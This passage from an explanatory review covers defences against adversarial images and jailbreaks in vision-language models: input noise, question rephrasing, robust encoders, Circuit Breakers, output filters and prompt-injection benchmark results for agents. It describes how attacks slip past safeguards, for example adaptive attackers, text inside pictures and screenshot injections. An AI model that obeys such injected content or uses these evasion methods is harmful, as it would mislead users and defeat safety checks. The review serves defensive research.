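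However, the gains didn't hold against an attacker who fully knew the defence and adapted the attack to it. Malik and colleagues call noise a practical "black-box" defence, but they use the term unusually. Their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only the details of how the picture is processed before it reaches the model.

Changing the text can also help against an image attack. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase the user's question, split it into simpler ones and combine the answers. They report consistent improvements on question answering, classification and captioning without retraining the model. This should work best against an image made for one question. Bailey and colleagues trained their images on thousands of questions, so rephrasing is less likely to stop those attacks.

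Malik and colleagues tried warning the model that the picture might have been altered, and also tried putting random characters or sentences before the question. With the ordinary encoder, these changes brought only marginal gains against their strongest attack.

### Retraining the vision encoder

Jain and colleagues note that vision encoders inherit the weaknesses of the image classifiers they resemble. The standard remedy comes from the same field. In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

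$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta,\ q),\ y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ are the weights being trained. The inner step searches for the most damaging change to the image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it.

Progress in defending image classifiers has been slow. Bailey and colleagues cite a public ranking for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The best accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

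Malik and colleagues put several robust encoders into LLaVA and attacked each resulting model directly. The table gives average caption quality (CIDEr) on two collections of photographs and average accuracy on four sets of questions, with and without their strongest attack at 8/255:

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
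| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE and Sim-CLIP keep their encoders' output close to CLIP's so that people can swap the encoders into existing models. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L, which has no such restriction, was trained against attacks from the start on a very large collection of captioned images. It also lost less performance on unaltered images.

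The last row adds adversarial training of the projector and language model, with the robust encoder left unchanged. With the ordinary CLIP model, the same training lowered the average caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under attack stayed at zero. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker can change at will. Training the robust encoder further at this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

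Even the best model in the table answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly under attack. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition* (Patel, Allie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation but gives far less protection. It breaks the encoder's output into a few main components and rebuilds the output from them to try to remove the adversarial part. In a test of matching pictures with captions, the defence raised the rate at which the right match came first after an attack from 7.5% to 19.8%. On a second collection, the rate rose from 3.8% to 11.9%.

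Training on attacked pictures may also make a model safer. Malik and colleagues trained their models to describe pictures and answer questions correctly, not to refuse harmful requests. They still report that the robust models produced substantially less toxic text when an adversarial picture accompanied a harmful request. This suggests that many jailbreak pictures depend on the same fragile features as pictures that cause wrong captions.

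The protection is limited because the training used changes of up to 4/255, while a jailbreaker can upload pure static. It also doesn't stop the model from reading words written in the picture, and a better encoder makes them easier to read. On a test of questions about text in photographs, the model scored 31.0% with FARE, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 42.9% with ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L, which resists hidden patterns better than FARE, is therefore probably also better at reading an instruction on a sign.

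### Defences on internal states

Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, retrains a language model so that its internal computation breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. Let $h$ be the original model's internal vector at some layer and $h'$ the retrained model's. Training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)\ \text{ on harmful examples}, \qquad \|h - h'\|^2\ \text{ on ordinary ones}$$

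On harmful examples, this pushes the new vector until it is at least perpendicular to the old one, so the later layers no longer receive the information required to continue the answer. The vectors for ordinary examples should stay unchanged.

This objective does not refer to the form of the input. A jailbreak image and a GCG text enter through different components, but for either to succeed, the language model has to compute a harmful answer. A defence that disrupts this computation can therefore work against both, even if its developers never trained it on images.

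Rando and colleagues tested this on Chameleon with Circuit Breakers trained only on text:

| Attack | Before | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image for each request, soft-choice version | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image for each request, embedding version | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| GCG text for each request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| One image for all requests, embedding version | 72.5% | 10.0% |
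| One GCG text for all requests | 46.3% | 1.3% |

The last two attacks were trained on 20 other requests. With 80 test requests, 10.0% is eight successes and 3.8% is three, so the defended results are too close to show whether text or images get past the defence more easily. But the defence, though trained on text, greatly reduced the success of both.

The test was fairly demanding because Rando and colleagues made new single-request attacks on the defended model instead of reusing old ones, and left the stand-in for the image tokenizer in place, which favours the attacker. But the attacks aimed only at the opening words of a compliant answer. An attacker who knows how Circuit Breakers works could also try to keep the internal vectors close to the original ones, which the tests didn't include.

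Circuit Breakers often made the model produce gibberish instead of a refusal, and the automated judge sometimes misclassified this gibberish as a successful jailbreak. Rando and colleagues therefore didn't count answers with more than 15 special characters as successes. Under the single-request GCG attack, 10.0% of the answers were unsafe and 37.5% were refusals, so more than half were neither. Gibberish is harmless, but it would make a product less useful if it appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

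In all these tests the harmful request was typed, and the picture only had to weaken the model's resistance. The results don't show whether the defence works when the harmful content is in the picture. Li and colleagues found many refusal neurons for typed requests but very few for harmful pictures, which is a reason to doubt that the defence would work equally well there.

A defence against harmful content also isn't designed to stop attacks whose output is harmless in itself. An image that makes the model talk like a pirate, recommend a certain phone or say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would probably get past it.

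OpenAI now deploys its two larger GPT-5.6 models with a related defence. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor these models' internal activations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The classifiers could cover both text and images for the same reason as Circuit Breakers, but the card doesn't establish that they work equally well for both.

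### Checking the answer

An output filter doesn't depend on whether an attack came through text or an image, because the dangerous answer is the same text either way. OpenAI scans certain GPT-5.6 conversations and blocks unsafe answers in real time. For image generation, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* card reports tests of the whole safety system. These tests count unsafe images blocked by the safeguards separately from requests that led to a safe image.

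Output filters work poorly against attacks whose output looks normal. If an altered photograph makes a model describe a street market that isn't there, the description contains nothing suspicious, and a filter would have to examine the photograph to find the mistake. If the filter uses a similar vision encoder, the same photograph may fool it too. An agent that clicks the wrong button poses a similar problem, because whether the click is harmful depends on what the user wanted.

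### What developers measure

Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, include tests with images. OpenAI's main image test measures how often a model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text with a picture. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 97.5% and 99.9% in four categories, about the same as earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a general improvement on the same test.

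These scores measure whether a model recognises a forbidden request when part of it is in a picture. The cards don't describe the pictures as optimised against the model, and a high score is weak evidence that the model can handle pictures that are. GPT-5.5 scored at least 98.3% in every category, but in the tests by Nie and colleagues described earlier, it overlooked most unsafe pictures after small pixel changes.

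*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, tests harder requests, including attacks that combine images and text. According to the project's web page, GPT-5.2 answered safely 97.24% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one of the benchmarks. The page attributes many failures to long conversations, role-play and complicated formatting, all of which also work in text, so the results don't isolate a weakness in the image input.

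Prompt injection tests resemble an attack through the image input more closely when the agent works from screenshots. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain after 20 or 30 attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. The difference between the two environments may come from the screenshots, but an agent in a graphical interface also has different tasks and tools.

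Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers computer use, and no attack succeeded in its 129 scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, which allows 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

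OpenAI's figures combine coding, tool use and computer use, so they don't show how many of the remaining successful attacks came through an image. The figures also come from a fixed set of 1,810 attacks that people had already found. In the *GPT-5.2* card, OpenAI acknowledges that its injection tests "overrepresent robustness", because it can test only the attacks it knows about.
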